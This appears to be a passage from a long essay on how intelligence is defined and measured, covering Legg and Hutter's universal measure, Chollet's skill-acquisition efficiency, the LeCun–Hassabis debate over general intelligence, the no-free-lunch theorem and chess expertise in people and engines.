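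*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit, because using these weights assumes that a preference for simplicity is intelligent, and an agent in a world of complicated patterns might do better without that preference.

The measure ranks simple agents plausibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can learn something in many environments. It scores higher still if its table covers the last two rounds, because it can discover, for example, that alternating between "up" and "down" earns a reward. Block's lookup table would also score well if it covered enough environments.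 Legg and Hutter accept this, because they care about how well a system works, whatever goes on inside it.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of *K*, you would have to check that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some of those shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always tell which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to serve as a test. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

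### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem is that *K* depends on the reference machine. A computer with a built-in maze command can describe a maze in a few bits, while one without it needs instructions for every wall. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B's rewards are the reverse. On the first computer the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. On the second computer the lengths are swapped. As a result, A scores higher on the first computer and B scores higher on the second.

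| | Score on first computer | Score on second computer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9/8 + 0.2/64 = 0.116 | 0.9/64 + 0.2/8 = 0.039 |
| Agent B | 0.2/8 + 0.9/64 = 0.039 | 0.2/64 + 0.9/8 = 0.116 |

A is about three times as intelligent as B when the first computer is the reference machine, and B is about three times as intelligent as A when the second is, though neither agent has changed. Switching reference machines can therefore change which agent ranks higher, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

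Mathematicians usually answer worries about *K* with the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program, so changing computers lengthens the shortest description by at most the length of the translator. That added length matters little when measuring the complexity of very long strings, but it matters more here because the description length is an exponent in the weights. A difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, and 100 bits by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change with the machine, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

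### An agent that never finds out

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be by examining AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of a perfect agent. AIXI treats the weights as a prior, an initial estimate of how likely it is to be in each environment. It updates this estimate with experience and chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but no agent can score higher on the universal measure, as long as AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

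For any fixed behavior that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior". This prior gives a great deal of weight to an environment that seems normal while the agent conforms to that behavior, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. Suppose AIXI's prior makes this environment ten times as likely as all others combined. AIXI then expects at most 1/11 of the maximum reward, about 0.09, from deviating, so it will conform as long as it expects more than that from conforming. While it conforms, its observations fit the punishing environment and a normal one equally well, so it never learns that the punishment isn't real. With such a prior, AIXI could keep predicting only every third digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s correctly, which is worse than guessing.

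Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built around one reference machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when the intelligence measure uses another. They also conclude that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible for some choice of reference machine.

An agent would score at least as high as another under any choice of weights if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this advantage over another. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads up to that situation and then gives the first agent reward forever and the second none, and another environment does the opposite.

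Nobody has found a principled way to choose the machine. The physicist Markus Müller looked for a natural weighting of computers based on how easily they imitate one another, and found that none exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines that need a short translator to and from an agreed standard, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Making AIXI explore more can eventually overcome a bad prior, though the agent may have to try actions that it has good reason to expect will be disastrous. This also changes only the agent, so the measure of intelligence still depends on the machine as much as before.

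A defender can fairly say that these examples are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind them unnatural. But a sensible person would use her knowledge of the world to reject a computer whose built-in assumptions include eternal punishment for getting out of bed, and the universal definition does not allow for that knowledge.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the difficulty is unavoidable because generality always depends on the mix of tasks, how they are scored and what resources the system may use. On this view, Legg and Hutter's weights are just one choice of how often each task comes up. Majumdar adds that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as generally intelligent, but this happens only if that status is all or nothing. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can't move the average by more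 than 0.01.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet chooses his tasks openly, and also thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. He describes a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the one stored for the most similar situation. With unlimited data, the program could master any video game, yet it would hardly generalise.

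He defines intelligence instead as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains relative to what it already knew and what it has been through. If we leave out the averaging over tasks and courses of practice, the formula is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty/(priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program you would still have to write if you already had the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the practice examples.

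Suppose a learner sees the number −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the next number is −0.1 and its label is also "true", that rule fails, but a learner who matched −0.1 to the nearest earlier number, 0.15, would get it right. Skill at a task counts for more in measuring intelligence when the task contains surprises like this.

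To see how this differs from a ranking by performance, imagine that Ann and Ben reach the same skill at a new game, but Ben needs more than twice as much experience. Cal learns more slowly still but practises until he is better than either of them. The fourth player is a program whose author wrote a good strategy into it. The numbers are invented:

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Chollet's score |
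|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Cal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Program | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Cal's experience is above 1 because a slow learner needs the same useful information more than once. A performance test ranks the program first, then Cal, then Ann and Ben tied. Chollet's formula puts Ann well ahead of Ben, and the program last.

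Legg and Hutter's measure accounts for speed of learning, since a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. But it gives full credit for built-in knowledge, which Chollet counts against a system. Legg and Hutter also argue that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources that went into it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet can agree about the rat, because his formula counts information and ignores brain size.

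An experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease is a better counterexample to Chollet's definition, because she seems intelligent whether she was a quick student or a slow one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) more generally doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and says that other definitions may be valid too.

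Like the universal measure, Chollet's formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute exactly and which depend on a reference machine. It can also be hard to say what counts as a prior. Chollet wants a test to control for innate knowledge but regards innate learning strategies as part of intelligence, and he admits that the line between them is partly subjective.

### Why Chollet keeps people in

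Chollet's formula doesn't mention people, but its scope (the set of tasks it averages over) and the value it gives each task both depend on them. Chollet argues that a measure needs a limited scope partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method beats any other across all possible problems weighted equally. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people because he thinks those are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He says we wouldn't even notice that a system was intelligent if its tasks had nothing in common with ours. He explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's approach and calls a human frame of reference "necessary".

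A comparison of people and machines on human tasks is fair only if both start with the same knowledge. Chollet proposes that tests assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with. This includes the expectation that objects persist and don't pass through each other, the idea that some things have goals and act on them, and a basic sense of number and geometry. The grid puzzles in his ARC benchmark follow this rule.

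Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject both definitions. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This would matter if the top of the scale were a target, but the scale can also rank systems far below it. They call Chollet's inconsistent, because he speaks of general intelligence while conceding that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. That objection is mostly to the word "general". Their own ideal is a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and also handle tasks that people can't. People would presumably still decide what is important.

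### From definitions to tests

The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo had already built a usable test on related principles in the late 1990s. As Legg and Hutter describe it, people or machines taking his C-Test have to continue sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that moves forwards two letters at a time. This item has a complexity of 12, and the easier a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9. Instead of *K*, the test uses a measure that also penalises programs for long running times, which makes the complexity computable. Each item has one explanation much simpler than the alternatives, so the right answer depends less on the reference machine. People's results were intuitively reasonable, but Legg and Hutter object that test-takers only have to spot patterns and never have to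 act.

For tests that do require action, they suggested generating random programs, using each as an environment and combining an agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical version. In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which presents interactive environments and makes them harder or easier depending on how well the agent is doing. The tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The environments are balanced so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

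In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic program that learns by trial and error, and the two did about equally well. Legg and Hutter had suspected that people might not do much better than simple programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses and may be of little help in an arbitrary environment.

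Most of us would conclude that the test had missed something, rather than that people are about as intelligent as Q-learning, and our main reason would be that people didn't come out on top. So we use people to check the measure even when its definition leaves them out. Legg and Hutter rely on a similar check when they point out that their measure ranks simple agents as we would intuitively expect.

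### Scales for separate abilities

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate every test question on 18 scales instead of relying on a single score. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. The classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

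They applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. GPT-4o rated the questions, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone made the test harder by repeating the most difficult questions 500 times, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

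Zhou and colleagues' method estimates each model's abilities only from that model's answers, whereas the results of a factor analysis can change when new test-takers join. This makes their method more useful for machines, because the population of models changes every few months.

In tests of 15 LLMs, knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, quantities, abstraction and understanding other minds. The question ratings could also be used to predict whether a model would get a particular question right, and on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks these predictions were clearly better than those of rival methods. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same project, stresses this advantage over ordinary benchmark scores, which neither explain a model's failures nor reliably predict its performance on new tasks. Newer models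 have since overtaken those in the study. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* extends the profiles to 21 models but has to extrapolate some scores past the hardest level that the ratings distinguish, so the scales will need harder questions to stay accurate.

Successful prediction on new tasks is good evidence that the scales describe something real about the models, but the scales are still defined partly by reference to people. Zhou and colleagues took their list of abilities from research on human psychology, animals and AI, and wanted each ability to make sense to human readers. The scale for the amount of work a task involves is based on how long a fully competent person would need to do it.

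### What a definition still has to choose

Block's Martians could use all of these methods without having heard of us. They could put Martian tasks into Chollet's formula, list Martian abilities for their scales, and calculate *K* on whatever computer seemed natural to them. They might then rank the same machines differently from us, though neither side would have made a mathematical mistake. Intelligence can therefore be defined without reference to people, but any definition that ranks agents also requires a decision about which problems matter more.

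In Legg and Hutter's measure, that decision lies in the choice of reference machine, and it is hard to see which agents the choice favours. Chollet's scope is explicitly human, so anyone can inspect it and object to a particular task. But his measure also excludes abilities that people have no use for, however quickly a machine acquires them.

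## Are people general, or specialised?

Chollet describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether it is general at all. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's term for success across all computable environments. Hassabis thinks a brain is general because it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

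The disagreement is partly about terminology. In an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, LeCun called "AGI" a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". But he also makes claims about what brains can and can't do, which he set out at length in February 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and left them incapable of most others, and that people overlook this because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

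### A scrambled eye and a very large number

LeCun made two other arguments in an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. In one, he imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve, which carries about a million fibres from the eye to the brain, and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information. But cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and points that lie side by side in the world would now reach cells with no connections between them. LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people. If so, the visual cortex is specialised for a world in which neighbouring things are related.

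Nobody has tried this on a child, but researchers have tried a rough equivalent on machines. Convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed for images, have local connections in much the same way. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks, turned each column into a pixel and trained small convolutional networks on the result. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the local connections were a handicap, but the networks still predicted well. LeCun's child might therefore learn to see better than he expects, although a table of data is much simpler than a street scene. Even if she saw nothing useful, she could still learn law or Portuguese, so having a specialised visual cortex doesn't make a person specialised overall.

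In his other argument, LeCun counts the ways a visual system could sort its inputs. A system that recognises a pattern sorts every possible input into "there" or "not there". Two fibres, each on or off, allow four inputs and so 2⁴ = 16 ways of sorting them. Ten fibres allow 1,024 inputs and about 10³⁰⁸ ways of sorting them. A million fibres allow 2^1,000,000 inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them. (In the interview, LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 for both, evidently by mistake.) A brain can sort inputs in only a tiny fraction of these ways, so he calls people "ridiculously specialized".

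He is right that the share is tiny, but it is tiny for everything else too. If describing all the connections in a brain takes 10¹⁶ bits, there are at most 2^(10¹⁶) possible brains of that kind. Each sorts the inputs in one way, and there are about 2^(10^301,030) functions. A computer that stored one bit on each of the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could compute at most 2^(10⁸⁰) of them, which is also a share close to zero. People, thermostats and the largest computer anyone could ever build can all compute almost none of the functions, so the count can't show that people are specialised compared with anything else.

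The claim about blind spots is harder to assess, because we can't list the things we haven't noticed. LeCun's example is a box of gas. We describe it by its pressure and temperature and ignore the motion of each molecule, and he suggests that the molecules might be moving in some highly ordered way that we aren't equipped to perceive. He may be right, but being unable to perceive something doesn't show that we can't understand it. People worked out that gases consist of molecules long before anyone could see one, and they discovered that some animals find their way by echoes, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention as something people can't do well.

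### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues draw on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often hard for computers, while tasks that people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for them. LeCun points out that computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. The usual explanation is that evolution had a very long time to make moving and seeing feel effortless because our ancestors' lives depended on them, whereas nobody's life depended on chess.

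The paradox is a good reason to distrust our sense of which tasks are difficult. Calculus mostly takes abilities that evolution had no reason to perfect, so finding it harder than walking doesn't show that it takes more intelligence. But the paradox does little to show that people can learn only a narrow range of things, because people can be much better at some things than others and still be able to learn a wide range.

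Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history, as an example. They ask whether he is "actually any good at chess" and answer that he isn't, because writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. In their view, he is good only compared with other people, who are all bad at chess. LeCun attributes this to human memory, which is too small to hold much of the branching tree of possible moves and replies that a chess program explores.

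Hassabis replied that Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time for each move, and that the amazing thing is that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His reply shifts the subject from how well people play to how many kinds of things they can learn, which is more relevant to generality. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people play chess at a low level by comparison, but he was still able to learn the game.

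Goldfeder and colleagues could insist that adapting to a task means reaching an "objectively" high level at it, not just a high level for a human, but it is hard to say what that level would be. If the standard is the best machine available, a system could stop being general just because someone else built a better chess engine. Chess engines are also odd evidence of human narrowness, since people designed them. A person who can't search ten million positions can get around that limit by building a machine that does.

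The 747 is strong evidence against the claim that people are good only at what mattered to their ancestors. It doesn't quite prove that brains are general, as Hassabis thinks it does, because it took thousands of engineers, who relied on centuries of other people's mathematics and metalwork. A clever hunter-gatherer could not have begun to build one. Still, each engineer learned her part with much the same brain as a hunter-gatherer's, and no part of that brain evolved for fluid dynamics.

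Insa-Cabrera's test is better evidence for LeCun's side than chess is, although Goldfeder and colleagues don't use it. People did only about as well on the test as Q-learning. People may need longer than a program to work out what a strange task is about, but the result suggests that much of our apparent generality depends on being given tasks in a form that suits our senses and experience.

### No free lunch

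Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the no-free-lunch theorem that true generality is mathematically impossible. David Wolpert proved a version of the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997.

Suppose there are three pictures, A, B and C, and each has the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible ways of labelling the pictures, or eight functions. One learner guesses that C has the same label as B, and another guesses the opposite:

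| Function | A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and a cleverer rule would do no better. If A is 1 and B is 0, only functions 5 and 6 fit what the learner has seen. C is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so any guess is right in exactly one of them. The same is true for the other three pairs of labels, so every possible rule scores exactly half, including one that tosses a coin.

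*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general formula. With *n* inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* labels already seen, *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions still fit. For any unseen input, *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these functions assign it each possible label, so the labels already seen never favour one answer over another. In the example, the two counts are 2 and 1.

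Experience alone doesn't teach us which functions to expect, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with a toy version of evolution. In an endless population of creatures, each is born with some function that turns the numbers 0 to 18 into numbers from 0 to 18. Every day a number comes up, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors handle those three correctly. On the fourth day the number is 0. If the original population contained every function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 gets it right, the same fraction as if the first three days had never happened.

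So both a learner and a species need some initial preference for certain patterns over others, which researchers call an inductive bias. Hassabis agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in whatever it is trying to learn. But the toy model is also a problem for LeCun. If evolution had fitted our ancestors *only* to the tasks they had already met, they would have failed at the next new one. Real creatures do cope with new tasks, so their abilities must extend beyond the ones they were selected on.

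### A world with patterns

The theorem applies only if all functions are equally likely. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the function is one in which C has the same label as B (numbers 1, 4, 5 and 8). The learner that guesses "same as B" is then right 90% of the time, and the one that guesses the opposite is right 10% of the time.

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* concludes that the theorem has basically nothing to do with AGI. It describes an AI that prints a brilliant scientific paper every few minutes, then a version that runs a thousand times faster, helped by as many copies of the mathematician John von Neumann as it likes. The theorem permits this because doing research is nothing like guessing the results of hidden dice rolls. Such an AI would have to fail in other possible worlds, but those worlds are strange. A commenter on the piece explains that one can be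 built by always making the next digit whichever of 0 and 1 the learner thinks less likely, so that noticing a pattern would be a reason to expect it to stop.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data look like random draws by trying to compress them, which almost never works on random data. The chance that any program can shorten a random string of 0s and 1s by even 20 digits is at most about one in 500,000. Yet Goldblum and colleagues shortened the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by a wide margin, even after counting the size of the neural network that did the compression. Almost all the functions that LeCun counted as impossible for a brain to compute are therefore of a kind that hardly ever occurs in the world, so being unable to compute them matters very little.

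They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to those that needed long ones. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings produced simple strings of digits far more often than chance would. The creatures in the toy model lacked this sort of initial preference. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that living things had one, because molecules fall into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones.

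What counts as simple still depends on the reference machine. To address this, Ebtekar and colleagues call a method of prediction *accessible* if a short program can specify it using all the information the learner already has. A method that works only because it contains next year's football results isn't accessible, so losing to it isn't a failing in the learner. The researchers then describe an ideal learner that combines the predictions of every program, giving shorter programs more weight, and prove that another method can beat it by a large margin only if that method already contains information about the answers.

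No computer could run this ideal learner, so people certainly don't. But it shows that a single learner can be general over everything with a discoverable pattern without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorem. Calling such a learner "specialised" in patterns would be misleading, because it leaves out only problems that have no pattern to discover.

Goldfeder and colleagues have another argument, which doesn't require a random world. Anything with a finite supply of energy has to divide it among its tasks, and if there are endlessly many, each gets almost nothing. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but someone who learns to read doesn't have to start again for each book. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they have something in common, but can also hurt because the tasks compete for the same capacity. How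 general a finite mind can be then depends on how much the tasks have in common, which is an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that they have a lot in common. The energy argument is more convincing about the very highest levels of performance, where a little wasted capacity matters, than about whether a mind can be broadly competent.

### What a universal machine can do, and how long it takes

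Hassabis based his own case on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. In 1936 Turing showed that one such machine can be *universal*, meaning that it can do anything another Turing machine can if its tape contains a description of that machine. Hassabis says that human brains and large AI models are approximately universal. Elon Musk publicly agreed.

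This argument has some merit. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any set of exact instructions. Neither a pocket calculator nor a digger wasp can. This is a difference in kind that LeCun's count of functions doesn't capture.

But Hassabis wants to show that people can *learn* anything computable, and a system may be able to carry out a procedure without being able to discover it. A universal machine can compute all eight functions in the table above, but if they are equally likely and it is shown the labels of A and B, it will still be right about C only half the time. An old home computer is also universal, apart from its limited memory, but it learns nothing until someone gives it a program for learning. Whether that program works well depends on its inductive bias, and universality doesn't guarantee a good one.

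Universality also has nothing to do with speed. Suppose a chess engine examines a million positions a second, and you need an hour to do the same calculation for one position. Reproducing one second of the engine's play would take you about 114 years without sleep, so you could match its play in principle but not in practice. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that a universal machine usually runs far more slowly than the machine it imitates, and that if intelligence means acting suitably in the circumstances, being too slow can make it much less intelligent. He also wonders whether the intelligence in such a case would belong to the imitator or to the description it was following.

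Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis along similar lines. They argue that even if brains are approximately universal, which they doubt, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can deal with only a small fraction of possible problems. They cite results on planning, where the work needed to find a good plan can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. Those results describe the worst cases, which people avoid when they plan holidays and bridges. But they do show that many problems are computable in principle and would still take any brain far too long to solve.

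Today's AI models may not be universal even in the approximate sense. Goldblum and colleagues observe that transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, do a limited amount of calculation for each input and can take in only a limited amount of text, so strictly speaking they fall short. Ebtekar and colleagues think that models which reason in steps before answering are moving closer to universality. Brains also have limited memory, and both brains and models can partly get round this by writing things down.

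Hassabis doesn't treat universality as enough for human-level AGI. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that existing AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun agreed that LLMs would not lead there. A month earlier, Hassabis had described both AI models and brains as approximate Turing machines. Hassabis's two statements are consistent, because a system might be able to learn something in theory without having learned it. But they imply that universality wasn't what separated people from the models of the time.

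Easwaran suspects that people discussing general intelligence often confuse the kind of intelligence people happen to have with Turing's idea of a machine that can compute anything. He would rather compare the ranges of problems that different things can solve. People are clearly more general than thermostats, and probably more general than bacteria and many animals, because they can do reasonably well at many of the problems those solve and at many others. But he thinks people's range differs too much from those of governments, Wikipedia, some animals and some neural networks for either side to count as more general.

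This is a better way to use the word than LeCun's or Hassabis's. It also answers Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that people define generality by what people can do and then congratulate themselves on having it. Saying that a person's range covers most of a thermostat's and extends far beyond it doesn't assume that human abilities are the standard.

### Horsepower and basketball

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of general intelligence for a different reason. He accepts *g* as a real variable that sums up many contributions to the brain's efficiency. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful way to rate a car but doesn't explain how cars move. But he considers "general intelligence" meaningless as a thing that engineers could build. He thinks people who try to define it either give a circular definition ("smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained)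 or imagine a magical power to solve any problem.

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball tactic is clever, for example, depends on whether you want to win or have taken money to lose, and it may also depend on whether you are playing under professional or college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce only "better and better gadgets", such as self-driving cars that don't need to be good at babysitting.

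The example proves less than he thinks. Winning and losing require different tactics, but a coach who can work out one set can usually work out the other, and she can adjust to college rules by reading them. Her ability to find tactics is therefore not specific to one goal. Pinker explains "using information" as reasoning with logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities, and these are the same whether the goal is to win, to lose or to look after a baby. LeCun defines intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which also sounds like a single ability with many uses.

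When Pinker wrote, GPT-3 was the best-known LLM, and he remarked that nobody used it to answer email or draft a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. People now use its successors for both, and to write software, without needing a separate gadget for each job. This doesn't supply the definition he asked for, and he could still say that these are all text tasks. But his argument gave engineers no reason to expect one system to do so many of them.

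## How do narrow systems differ from general ones?

Pinker's gadgets would all be narrow systems, each built or trained for one kind of task, no matter how well it performs. The chess engine is the best-studied example, because psychologists have spent eighty years examining how people play chess.

### How a chess master chooses a move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position and had them think aloud while they chose a move. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, or perhaps fewer. The difference was that good moves occurred to the masters, while weaker players spent their time on bad ones.

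Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated de Groot's experiment with one of the original positions and 48 Swiss players at four levels. The masters mentioned 58 positions on average before deciding and the weakest group 34, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be chance. The masters did look slightly further ahead, averaging five half-moves against about three for the weakest group. They were also more selective, considering 3.2 first moves against 6.5 for good club players. One of those club players searched the longest line, 23 half-moves, and Gobet suspects that he didn't know when to stop.

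The masters considered 4.8 positions a minute. That counts only what they said aloud, so the real rate was probably higher. People also search much more when a position is very complicated, and players have become faster since de Groot's day, but *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) still supports his overall conclusions.

If chess masters don't search much more than weaker players, their good moves must come from something else. Chase and Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the same pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

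So the master didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he remembered familiar groups of four or five pieces, which they called chunks, as single items, and that knowing these patterns also helped him find good moves. Their experiment had only three players, too few to reliably detect a small effect, and it missed one. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest players did better than the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, remembered about one more piece on a random board and about five more in a position from a real game. Gobet and Simon argue that a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and that a master recognizes more of them because he knows more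 patterns.

Chess skill is rather narrow in people too. Gobet and Simon cite a 1927 study in which top masters did better than other people on tests with chess material but not on other tests.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had two main parts: one searched through possible moves and replies, and the other scored the resulting positions. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a paper by Turing from the early 1950s. To choose a move, the program assumes that its opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose it is playing White and has two options. After the first, Black can leave White either three points ahead or one point behind. After the second, Black can leave White either one point ahead or level. The first option is therefore worth −1 and the second 0, so the program plays the second, even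 though the first offers a bigger possible gain.

The method is simple but needs enormous speed. Deep Blue examined 100 million to 200 million positions a second on custom chips. Its engineers wrote the scoring formula themselves, with advice from grandmasters.

This approach failed at Go, because Go allows far more moves at each turn and it is hard to write down what makes a position good. Programs improved after 2006, when they began to sample lines of play instead of trying to cover them all, but they did not beat the best players until they used neural networks. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

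AlphaZero, its successor, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the probabilities to choose which lines to explore and the estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the moves the search selected and its estimates come closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

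*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examines 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, examines 70 million. DeepMind (2018) later gave the figures as 60,000 and roughly 60 million.

| Player | Positions per second | Source of its judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Masters in Gobet's experiment | 0.08 | Patterns learned over years of play |
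| AlphaZero | 60,000–80,000 | A network trained by self-play |
| Stockfish, 2017–18 | 60–70 million | A formula written by people |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 100–200 million | A formula written by people |

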